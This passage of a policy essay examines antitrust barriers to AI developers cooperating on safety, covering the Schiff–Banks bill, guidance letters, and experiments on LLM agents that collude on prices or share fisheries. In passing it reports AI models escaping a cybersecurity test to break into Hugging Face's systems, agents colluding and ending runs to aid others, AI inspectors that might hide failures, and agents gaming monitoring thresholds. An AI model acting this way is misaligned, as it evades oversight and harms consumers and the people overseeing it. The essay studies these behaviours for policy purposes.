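| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | At once | Everyone's, by ruling out the per se rule and reducing damages | Agreements to limit output |
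| Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Probably months | Everyone's | Whether the president is willing |
| Schiff–Banks bill | At once, if Congress passes it | Everyone's, if the developers prove their purpose | How long a delay may last and whether it is worth the cost |
| Legal requirement | Slow to pass | Everyone's, because developers need no agreement | Whether the government sets the right limits |

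### Guidance and review letters

In 2000, the Justice Department and the FTC issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a joint project whose members together held 20 percent of the market or less, unless it involved something illegal per se, such as price fixing. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and sought public comment on a replacement in February 2026.

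Several research organizations, including RAND and the Mercatus Center, urged the agencies to issue guidance covering cooperation on AI security, according to Just Security. The agencies had not done so by August, and antitrust experts were still calling for it in November.

Restoring the old text would do little for AI developers. The leading companies together probably hold far more than 20 percent of the market, and a court might treat a joint delay as illegal per se. New guidance would help more if it used realistic examples, such as an engineer who calls a rival about a way around both companies' safeguards.

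A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would challenge it. The department replies with a business review letter, and the FTC offers similar advisory opinions. In their Just Security article, Schnabel and Crane consider the process too slow, but early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer requests about public-health projects within seven days of receiving the information they needed.

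Even a letter issued promptly would cover only the plan described and state only the department's current intentions. A researcher cannot describe an unexpected weakness in advance, but the department could approve a standing procedure for reporting such weaknesses, so each report would not need a separate letter.

### The cybersecurity precedent

Guidance alone did not settle the same question about cyber threats. The agencies' April 2014 statement in favor of sharing threat information did not bind private plaintiffs or the states, and Congress addressed this 20 months later with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Schnabel and Crane accept that the Act may have changed little about what was legal, but they see its main benefit as certainty, because a company's lawyers could now rely on a statute.

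This is a good precedent for exempting warnings about AI risks, most of which are probably legal already, but a weaker one for exempting joint delays. A court might well find a joint delay illegal, so a statute allowing it would change the law as well as clarify it.

The 2015 Act also lists conduct it does not permit, including price fixing, boycotts, and exchanges of customer lists or information about future competitive planning. The Schiff–Banks bill has a similar list but leaves out customer lists and competitive planning, probably because developers have to discuss customers to compare suspicious accounts and future plans to arrange a delay. But the same information would help them divide customers or avoid competing launches.

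Congress has had to keep extending the 2015 Act, and it left a renewal out of the December 2025 defense bill, according to MeriTalk. The Schiff–Banks bill has no expiry date, so developers wouldn't face this uncertainty, but Congress would never have to review how they had used the exemption.

### Joint research and government-led talks

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint testing, and partners don't need anyone's permission to use it. To limit their liability to actual damages, partners must notify the agencies within 90 days of signing a research contract. The agencies then publish the partners' names and the general subject of the research.

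In March 2026, Felstead suggested in Lawfare that Congress could add safe harbors for safety work to existing frameworks. Extending the research statute to informal exchanges between engineers would be a modest change. Extending it to joint delays would achieve less, because the statute only guarantees that courts will apply the rule of reason, and they probably would not count safety as a justification under that rule.

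The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, offers stronger protection. The president can invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that supports national defense, which includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defense against federal and state antitrust claims. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that no option less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose. A federal official chairs the meetings where companies develop the agreement, which expires after five years unless the government renews it.

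In August 2020, five months into the COVID-19 emergency, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this law to let medical suppliers coordinate the distribution of scarce equipment. The procedure would suit Amodei's idea of having the government mediate between developers. But developers cannot start it themselves, and the Trump administration has dismissed their request for an exemption. The government would also have to explain how slowing AI development supports national defense.

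### The risks and purposes the bill covers

Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced S. 5105, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on July 23, 2026. The bill would exempt some cooperation among AI developers from antitrust law. Its information-sharing clause would let developers exchange information about covered risks and give each other software, hardware, data or staff to deal with them. Its delay clause would let them agree to delay or limit AI development, training, testing, release or use to reduce those risks. The exemption would extend to state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law.

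The bill covers six risks. A "covered nation" is China, Russia, North Korea or Iran.

| Covered risk | Example |
|---|---|
| A covered nation steals, copies, weaponizes or develops AI in a way that seriously threatens national security | A Chinese lab uses fake accounts to copy a model |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | A model gives usable instructions for making a pathogen |
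| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious effects on security or public health likely | An AI agent shuts down part of a power grid |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee it or shut it down | A model disables the software that monitors it |
| AI improves itself or other AI, creating a substantial risk of any of the above | Automated research produces a model that its developer can't control |
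| AI is vulnerable to unauthorized access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above or benefits a covered nation | A security flaw lets a thief copy a model |

The list does not include fraud, discrimination or job losses. The bill is still broad, because it defines a covered risk as the "potential" for a listed outcome and sets no minimum probability. Most frontier models have some potential to help with a cyberattack, so developers could often truthfully name a covered risk, even if it had little to do with why they were cooperating.

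The bill therefore excludes cartels mainly by requiring an "exclusive purpose", although it allows an "insubstantial part" of an action to have other purposes. Suppose one developer is ready to release a model and its rival needs two more months. A joint 60-day delay would reduce the danger and also let the rival catch up. This commercial benefit would not by itself end the exemption, because the test is the purpose of the delay. But if the rival's executives had written that they mainly wanted time to catch up, the rival could lose the exemption. A court would have to decide how much of a mixed motive is insubstantial, because the bill does not specify how to measure it.

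A developer that receives information must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to limit other uses. It could, for example, let its security team see a rival's report but keep the report from the staff who set prices and plan products.

The delay clause also covers limits on testing, which can improve safety because some tests are dangerous. After OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, developers might reasonably agree not to run such tests on internet-connected computers. But they could also seek protection for an agreement simply to test less, if they could prove it was meant to reduce a covered risk.

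### Proof, notice and injunctions

The exemption is an affirmative defense, so developers must prove that they more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose it covers. This makes the exemption harder to abuse but less reassuring to developers. A judge usually cannot determine a company's motives from the complaint alone, so developers might have to hand over internal documents and pay for years of litigation before they win.

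In the earlier example, two developers would agree to pause only if their expected liability, L, was less than 2 each. With a 20 percent chance of a judgment costing 15, L was 3. Suppose the bill cut that chance to 5 percent but each developer still spent 0.5 on its defense. Then

L = 0.05 × 15 + 0.5 = 1.25,

and the pause becomes worthwhile. If courts interpreted "exclusive purpose" unpredictably and the chance fell only to 12 percent, L would be 2.3 and the developers would keep racing.

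Under the bill, developers must send the Justice Department's antitrust chief a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction before they delay or limit AI together. They need neither approval nor a reply, so they could begin the delay the same day. That speed is valuable in an emergency, but the bill sets no maximum length for a delay and does not require developers to show that a milder step would fail.

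The bill would require the department to keep the whole notice confidential and use it only in connection with injunctions. Secrecy makes sense for a report that explains how a model could help someone make a weapon, but it also means subscribers might never learn that developers had agreed to delay a product. Read literally, the restriction on use would also stop the department from passing the warning to biosecurity officials. Congress could require the department to publish the companies' names and the length of the delay while keeping the technical details secret, much as the agencies publish basic facts about joint research projects.

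The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law if the developers fail to prove their defense. If they do prove it, the court can still stop the agreement if the attorney general shows that it is reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. A pause by the leading developers might meet that condition if it let a less careful rival take over the market.

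The attorney general could not stop a pause just because its cost far exceeded its benefit, as long as it reduced the risk of an accident. In the earlier market example, a half-year delay cost buyers 1,600. If an accident would do 160,000 of harm and the delay cut its probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected benefit would be 160, a tenth of the cost.

In June 2026, Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed similar language that gave the government more control, in an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026). It required developers to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could seek an injunction if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or were "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The July bill dropped the FTC's role and the second, broader ground for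 an injunction. That makes the exemption more predictable for developers but gives buyers less protection.

### Price fixing under a delay agreement

The bill bans using the exemption for price fixing, dividing markets, monopolizing, boycotts or exchanging information about prices or costs, but the ban applies only to the information-sharing clause. The sponsors' publicity omits this limit. A summary by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, titled after the bill, lists price fixing among the things that would stay illegal. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) describes the bill as explicitly prohibiting price fixing. Neither document mentions that developers could agree to delay their models, although the summary refers to "coordinated action".

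A minimum price would probably stay illegal under the bill. It does not make a model safer, so developers would struggle to prove that safety was its only purpose. They might argue that a higher price limits use of a dangerous model, or that the extra revenue pays for safety research. A court would probably be skeptical, because developers could limit access without raising the price and fund research out of existing profits. The bill also preserves private lawsuits over any conduct that isn't exempt.

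Dividing a market is harder to rule out. Suppose one developer leads in AI for biology and another in AI for cybersecurity. Citing the danger of weapons, they agree that each will hold back its model in the other's strongest field. Each restriction would reduce a covered risk, but together they would leave each company with less competition in the field it leads. Plaintiffs could not rely on the explicit ban on dividing markets, so they would have to argue that the developers had failed to prove their purpose.

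The sponsors may have left the delay clause out of the ban because a joint refusal to release a model can resemble a boycott. Congress could solve this by applying the ban on price fixing, market division and exchanges of price information to delays, but not the ban on boycotts.

The ban on boycotts also complicates the bill's main stated aim. Developers could share evidence about accounts they suspect of copying their models, but if they agreed to close those accounts together, a plaintiff could call it a boycott, which the information-sharing clause does not permit. The developers would probably have to use the delay clause, argue that they were limiting the use of AI, and notify the Justice Department before closing the accounts. They could avoid this by sharing the evidence and each deciding separately whether to close the accounts.

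### The bill applied to three cases

Suppose a developer discovers a prompt that makes its own model and two rivals' models explain how to produce a nerve agent. It could tell the rivals' security teams immediately, without notifying the government, and lend them staff to help fix it. The exchange would probably be legal today, but the bill would let the company's lawyers approve such warnings in advance. If the prompt only made the models write insults, the exemption would not apply, and the lawyers would have to rely on existing law. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". If companies still shared few warnings after the bill passed, that would be good evidence that rivalry was the main obstacle.

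Suppose a model fails a biological-weapons test and three developers agree to delay similar models for 60 days. The delay clause is meant to protect this kind of agreement. The developers should notify the Justice Department first, describe the failed test and name the models affected. Their defense would be stronger if an outside laboratory had confirmed the result and each developer could release its model as soon as its safeguards worked. A longer delay would probably need a new notice, because the first covered only 60 days.

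Without the exemption, a 60-day delay could cost the developers $120 million in damages if the defense failed. This estimate uses the earlier assumptions about subscribers, which put the damages for a six-month pause at $360 million.

Finally, suppose the developers delay their models for six months and also agree not to charge less than $25 a month for their existing ones, which now cost $20. Ten million subscribers would pay an extra $300 million over that time. The minimum price would almost certainly fall outside the exemption. The bill is less clear about whether the delay would stay exempt. If a court treated the whole deal as one action, a substantial part of it would have another purpose, so the delay would lose its protection too. If the court treated the two promises separately, the developers could keep the exemption for the delay and still be liable for the price fixing.

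Judging the whole deal together would do more to deter developers from adding a price term, because doing so would put the entire agreement at risk. But a developer might then lose its protection because one executive had discussed prices on the side. The bill would work better if Congress stated which reading it intended.

### The attempt to use the defense bill

Supporters first tried to put the exemption into the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Latta proposed his amendment in June, and Schiff and Banks submitted theirs on July 13. The Congressional Record (2026) lists the senators' amendment as "ordered to lie on the table", which means the Senate could take it up later but had not voted on it.

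Both amendments protected exchanges of information to coordinate a delay, but did not mention agreements. A plaintiff could have argued that developers were free to discuss a delay but not to agree to one. The separate bill that Schiff and Banks introduced ten days later explicitly covered agreements, which made the exemption more useful to developers but also gave its critics more to object to.

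Gold reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defense legislation earlier in the year, so the idea had apparently come close to succeeding before the public argument over a slowdown. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

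PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* records that the separate bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Latta introduced a U.S. House version, H.R. 9914, with eight cosponsors from both parties, and it went to the House Judiciary Committee. No vote on either version had been reported by early December 2026.

The bill's supporters include Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a policy expert at the conservative Heritage Foundation. Google would benefit directly, but several other supporters have no AI products to sell. Much of their published support concerns foreign espionage and information sharing, so it is weaker evidence that they support joint delays.

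### Guidance or an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether competitors who agree to slow the rollout of AI for safety reasons should get special protection. Of the seven respondents it quotes, four prefer agency guidance to an exemption, two reject an exemption without asking for guidance, and one would accept either.

The experts who prefer guidance doubt that Congress would write a good exemption. One expects that a single rule for every situation would work badly. Another fears that short-term politics will shape a statute and that technology will soon make it obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance. But a company planning a costly project may see that flexibility as a risk. The agencies withdrew the 2000 guidelines without replacing them, and one of these experts also wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

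Schnabel and Crane agree that guidance would be a good first step, but they think it is not enough because it would not stop private or state lawsuits. *Buist v. Anthropic*, which came a few weeks after their article, supports this point. Schnabel and Crane also think the bill's safeguards make abuse "highly unlikely". This is persuasive if the abuse is a price floor, but less so if it is a long delay that addresses a real but small risk and also suits the companies commercially.

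The two sides disagree less about sharing information than about delays. The Chamber asked the experts only about slowing or coordinating the rollout of AI, so their answers do not show that they oppose an exemption for warnings. Guidance might be enough to encourage warnings, since the law already mostly favors them and company lawyers mainly need reassurance. It would help much less with a joint delay, because the agencies could promise not to sue but could not stop a judge from finding the delay illegal in a subscriber's lawsuit.

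Hanley and Rao called the companies' request for an exemption a ruse, but they accept that AI safety talks may be useful. They want to structure such talks as a temporary measure "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Rules limiting who takes part and what they discuss would reduce the danger of a cartel. Without an exemption, however, companies that agreed to delay a product could still be sued, even if the talks were well run.

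Congress could pass the bill's information-sharing clause largely as written and attach conditions like those in the Defense Production Act to the delay clause. The attorney general would have to find that no milder step would work, and the delay would end on a fixed date unless the government renewed it. For emergencies, Congress could allow a delay of perhaps 30 days to begin on notice alone while the attorney general decides whether it may continue.

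### A requirement instead of an agreement

One expert the Chamber surveyed preferred regulating frontier AI in advance over exempting its developers from antitrust law. A law requiring every developer to hold back a model that failed a test would bind even companies that refused to join a voluntary pause, so a careless company that was behind could not legally use the pause to take over the market.

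Some proposals for joint action could fairly easily become legal requirements. Schnabel and Crane note that a recent executive order calls for a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. A company that offered 90 days on its own might fall behind its competitors, so Schnabel and Crane want developers to be able to agree with each other to offer more time. Congress could instead require every developer to allow 90 days.

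*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would provide part of such a system through audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. These would make it easier to check what each company is doing, but would not by themselves slow any of them down.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several ways for the government to control the speed of AI development. One would adjust companies' incentives according to how risky their AI is. The proposal acknowledges that assessing risk is subjective, which would make this version more vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government than simpler limits would be.

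It would not entirely remove the antitrust problem either. The AI Futures Project expects that companies would have a reason to coordinate on safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient, because this would lower each company's assessed risk. But such an agreement could raise costs for customers, and a plaintiff could challenge it as a restraint of trade. Congress would have to exempt that coordination or have the regulator set the standard itself.

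## Can AI advisers help rivals cooperate on safety without helping them fix prices?

Suppose two AI developers each ask an AI adviser whether to pause a dangerous line of research. As in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each gets 4 if both pause and 2 if neither does, but if only one pauses, it gets 1 and its rival gets 6. An adviser that considers only its client's payoff will tell each developer to keep racing, because racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does. If both follow this advice, each gets 2 instead of 4. If the clients are shops setting prices, the same kind of adviser will tell each to undercut the other, and buyers benefit.

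Better information does not guarantee that good advice leads to a good result. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) studies markets such as hiring, where every employer may rationally adopt the same accurate source of advice even though employers as a group would do better with less accurate private advice. The paper proves that the best possible result is at most twice as good as the one the employers reach. That limit applies to this kind of market, and we can infer little from it about a race that endangers outsiders.

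AI could help rivals negotiate an agreement, check that they keep it, or make commitments that bind only if the other side commits too. All three uses would help a cartel just as much.

### Negotiating a limit

An AI negotiator could draft many versions of a testing agreement, ask each developer in confidence which ones it would accept, and suggest one that both prefer to racing. This idea is still a proposal, but experiments have tested the simpler question of whether language-model agents can agree to limit their use of a shared resource.

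The best-known test is GovSim, the shared-resource simulation mentioned earlier. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes its rules. A lake holds up to 100 units of fish, and in each of up to 12 rounds every agent privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 units, but if fewer than 5 units remain, the fishery collapses. Between rounds the agents learn what everyone caught and can negotiate. Five agents can take 10 units each indefinitely, because the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 11, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth catch empties the lake.

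*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures in the original experiment to poor reasoning about the long-term effects of each catch. Letting agents make their own rules can help. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) let five agents propose and vote on rules, which the software then carried out. This raised the share of communities that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were abundant, but the advantage disappeared when the lake could not feed all five agents. A safety race resembles the abundant lake if every developer can stay in business, but is closer to the lake with too few fish if only one developer can win.

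An agent that can negotiate a fishery's catch limit can also negotiate a cartel's output quota, and agents in Andon Labs' simulations have already agreed on prices by email. AI negotiators may help cartels more than they help safety agreements, because a price is a single number, while rivals may need many pages to define adequate testing.

### Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Two developers could let an AI inspector read their test records on a sealed computer. The inspector would report only whether each had run the agreed tests, and the operator would then delete its copy of the records. Each developer could trust the result without learning how capable its rival's models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, that knowledge makes teams take more risks.

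Better detection would also make it possible to enforce a pause with smaller penalties. In the earlier example, a developer kept its word only if the chance of getting caught times the penalty was more than 2. If an inspector raised that chance from one in four to four in five, the penalty would have to exceed only 2.5 instead of 8.

Cartels have the same problem when members secretly give customers discounts. An inspector that read every invoice and reported only whether anyone had broken the agreed price would make cheating unprofitable, and members would need to exchange fewer incriminating documents.

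Developers would also have to trust the inspector. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) worry that AI agents meant to check each other may cooperate instead. They cite reports that some agents in the Hugging Face break-in ended their own runs to obtain information for others. An inspector built on the same model as the system it inspects might similarly help hide a failure.

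### Commitments that depend on each other

Repeated play cannot sustain a pause if one breakthrough settles the race, but a conditional commitment can work even in a game played only once. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes an idea that Tennenholtz published in 2004, in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before choosing a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by replacing their own program.

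Suppose developer A submits a program that pauses if B's program is an exact copy of it and otherwise keeps racing.

| Program B submits | A's move | B's move | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of A's | Pause | Pause | 4 | 4 |
| Always race | Race | Race | 2 | 2 |
| Always pause | Race | Pause | 6 | 1 |

B gets 4 by submitting the copy and at most 2 by submitting anything else. The same holds for A, so both pause.

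Requiring exact copies is impractical, because one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues discuss a more flexible program by Critch and colleagues, which cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that its rival will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other if they may search for long enough proofs, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. If a short enough proof existed that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement "both cooperate" would be true. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, says that a system able to prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can also prove the statement. A proof that both cooperate therefore exists, and each program finds it.

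Analyzing another program's code has been harder in practice than in theory. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament of programs that could read each other's code, where analysis was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models to interpret other players' programs approximately. Language models may handle unfamiliar code better, but their interpretations provide less assurance than a proof.

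According to Duclaux and colleagues, the "program" can also be a company's bylaws. A developer could adopt a rule to stop training above a certain level if its rival has an equivalent rule. However, directors can repeal a bylaw after the rival has relied on it, whereas in the theory each program runs as submitted.

Sellers could use conditional commitments to fix prices by replacing "pause" with "charge the high price". In theory, such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, including monopoly profits. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated programs with only partial knowledge of each other. More transparency increased both how much cooperation could last in equilibrium and how much emerged when successful programs spread. A regulator might therefore want developers to be able to read each other's safety commitments but sellers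 to keep their pricing programs private.

### When rivals consult the same model

A shared adviser could align rivals without any negotiation. Suppose a developer believes that its rival will get and follow the same recommendation with probability r, and will do the opposite otherwise. Pausing is then worth 4r + (1 − r) and racing 2r + 6(1 − r), so pausing looks better when

r > 5/7.

An adviser that reasons this way could tell both developers to pause, and both shops to charge the high price. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* discusses functional decision theory, which supports such reasoning between similar decision-makers. Critics of the theory object that one client's choice does not cause the other's, so a developer whose rival is going to pause still earns more by racing.

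A company that advises both rivals avoids this dispute because it chooses both recommendations. In Harrington's model, described earlier, from *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition* (2022), the supplier makes prices follow demand more closely instead of raising them on average. Higher average prices might let its customers afford a larger fee, but fewer firms would buy the software, because a firm could do better by refusing it and competing against a rival that used it.

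Harrington and Ortner (2025), in *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm*, reach a similar result when firms may ignore the recommendations. The linear market used earlier, where the competitive price is 4, illustrates their model. Suppose the demand level a is 12 in half of the neighborhoods and 8 in the rest. Firms with their own equally well-informed programs would charge 4.67 and 3.33. If firms had to follow a common supplier's program, the supplier would set prices of 5 and 3. The average price is 4 in both cases, but buyers are worse off overall with the supplier's program because it raises prices in the high-demand neighborhoods, where they buy most.

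Each firm would then prefer to charge a little less than 5 where demand is strong. Harrington and Ortner's supplier prevents this by threatening to refuse future service to firms that ignore its recommendations. A common adviser can thus enforce its recommendations on rivals that have made no promises to each other. The same threat could hold developers to a safety recommendation, although the leading developers are more likely to consult their own models than to depend on one supplier.

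These reassuring results about average prices depend on how the supplier is paid. Harrington's 2022 model assumes a flat fee, since a supplier paid out of competitors' profits could act as a cartel manager. In *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law*, Harrington also warns that a supplier may have reason to recommend prices above the competitive level without its customers' knowledge. He discloses in his paper with Ortner that a defendant in a lawsuit over pricing software had retained him, though nobody connected with the lawsuit funded the study.

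A general-purpose language model may recommend high prices even if no one designed it to. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyze two sellers that use the same model. The model has some initial tendency to recommend high prices and learns from new data over time. The outcome depends on how consistently its answers follow that tendency. Prices always end up competitive if consistency is below a critical level, but above that level they can end up either competitive or collusive, depending on the model's initial tendency. Firms often want consistent answers for good reasons, such as making decisions reproducible, so they could cross the critical level without meaning to collude. The result is theoretical, and the paper's abstract does not tie it to any particular commercial model.

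Having rival firms use different AI models does not reliably prevent collusion. Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's markets or stop firms from dividing a market in *Institutional AI*.

A shared adviser is also a problem for safety, because everyone who relies on it tends to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of forecasting agents built on the same model, and 0.40 between those of agents built on different ones. Ten agents are worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters at the first correlation and about 2.2 at the second. Ten developers that asked the same model whether a release was safe might therefore get little more than one independent opinion.

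Language models may also be slow to choose differently from each other when they should. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero and colleagues in which people learned to do so when it brought higher payoffs, while language models kept choosing alike.

### Making collusion unprofitable for agents

A firm could instruct its agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* compared this with enforced rules in the two-good market described earlier, a Cournot market in which firms choose quantities and the price depends on total output. It tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 runs under each of three sets of rules. It scored how far the two firms divided the market between them, from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

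In the first, nothing restrained the agents. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output for signs of market division. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. A firm that returned to competing could earn credits that reduced its fines. The agents received a notice of their status every round.

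| Rules | Average score (0–4) | Runs with severe market division | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Enforced public rules | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, while the enforced rules lowered the score for all six pairings. But the enforced rules did not deter everyone. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. The researchers had designed it so that the chance of a sanction times its cost would exceed the gain from colluding. The same condition applies to deterring a developer from breaking a pause.

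The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the program penalized specialization and concentration, and the researchers used the same two measures to score the result. Agents could have learned to keep both measures low while restricting total output by other means. *Institutional AI* acknowledges that fixed thresholds can be gamed this way. The program also needed only public information, so the experiment does not show that an AI inspector could check confidential safety records.

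Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, tested remedies for high prices. He used DeepSeek-V3.1 in Fish and colleagues' two-firm market with both of their instruction wordings, the first stressing profitability and the second undercutting. He tested each remedy in seven 300-period runs per wording.

One remedy warned the agents in their instructions that someone was monitoring the market. Another deducted expected damages from a firm's profit, calculated as the chance of detection times the firm's accumulated overcharges. The agents saw only the reduced profit and showed no clear sign of realizing there was a regulator. The last remedy added a third seller that set its prices at random around the old competitive level.

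| Remedy | Average price, first wording | Average price, second wording | Competitive price | Runs above it, first wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

Damages worked better than a warning, even though they averaged only about 5 percent of profit by the end of the runs with the first wording. But Garra's simulated regulator had the exact competitive price, which a real one would have to estimate. The third seller had the largest effect, partly because a new competitor takes customers from the others whether or not they are colluding. Garra used a single model and few runs, and he calls his estimates exploratory.

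Instructions alone can work well on some agents. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1 and far below the competitive price. Yet in *Institutional AI*, the written ban raised GPT-5 Mini's average score from 2.93 to 3.60. One possible reason is that an agent can obey a ban on high prices just by cutting its price, but to avoid dividing a market, it has to keep making a good that its rival makes more cheaply, which may look like a mistake. A firm therefore cannot assume that an instruction that prevents one kind of collusion will prevent another.

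Changing the type of oversight also affects different models differently. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, Anto and Vazquez found that vetoing prices brought Claude Sonnet 4 to the competitive level, while GPT-5.4 mini stayed above it under every intervention they tried.

### Helping with one kind of coordination only

These market experiments reward agents for competing, while GovSim rewards them for holding back. An agent that always refused to coordinate would do well in Garra's market but empty the lake in GovSim. *Institutional AI* cites a survey by Idowu and colleagues that lists distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open challenge. A more useful test would put the same agents in both settings, with similar payoffs and instructions, and count how often they both protected the lake and competed on price.

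A client could mislead even an agent that passed. Suppose a developer asks its adviser to draft an agreement with a rival that neither company will release a new model before June. The agreement may protect the public if a test has shown that both companies' models can help someone make a weapon, but it is an ordinary output restriction if the developer invented the danger to give itself time to catch up. The developer can make the same request in both cases, and the adviser may have no way to check whether the danger is real.

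It may be safer to limit what each agent can see and do than to rely on its judgment of motives. A safety adviser could have access to test results but not to prices, costs or customer lists. A pricing agent could have no way to contact rivals and no confidential data about them. An outside body could record everything the safety advisers exchanged. This design is a proposal, though it draws on evidence that some agents charge less when they cannot see a rival's prices.

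Separating the agents would work for warnings and joint testing, which do not require rivals to discuss what they will sell. Separation would not be enough for a pause, because the developers would be agreeing on a release date. An AI adviser could draft the terms and check that both sides kept to them, but someone independent of the developers would still have to confirm that the danger was real.
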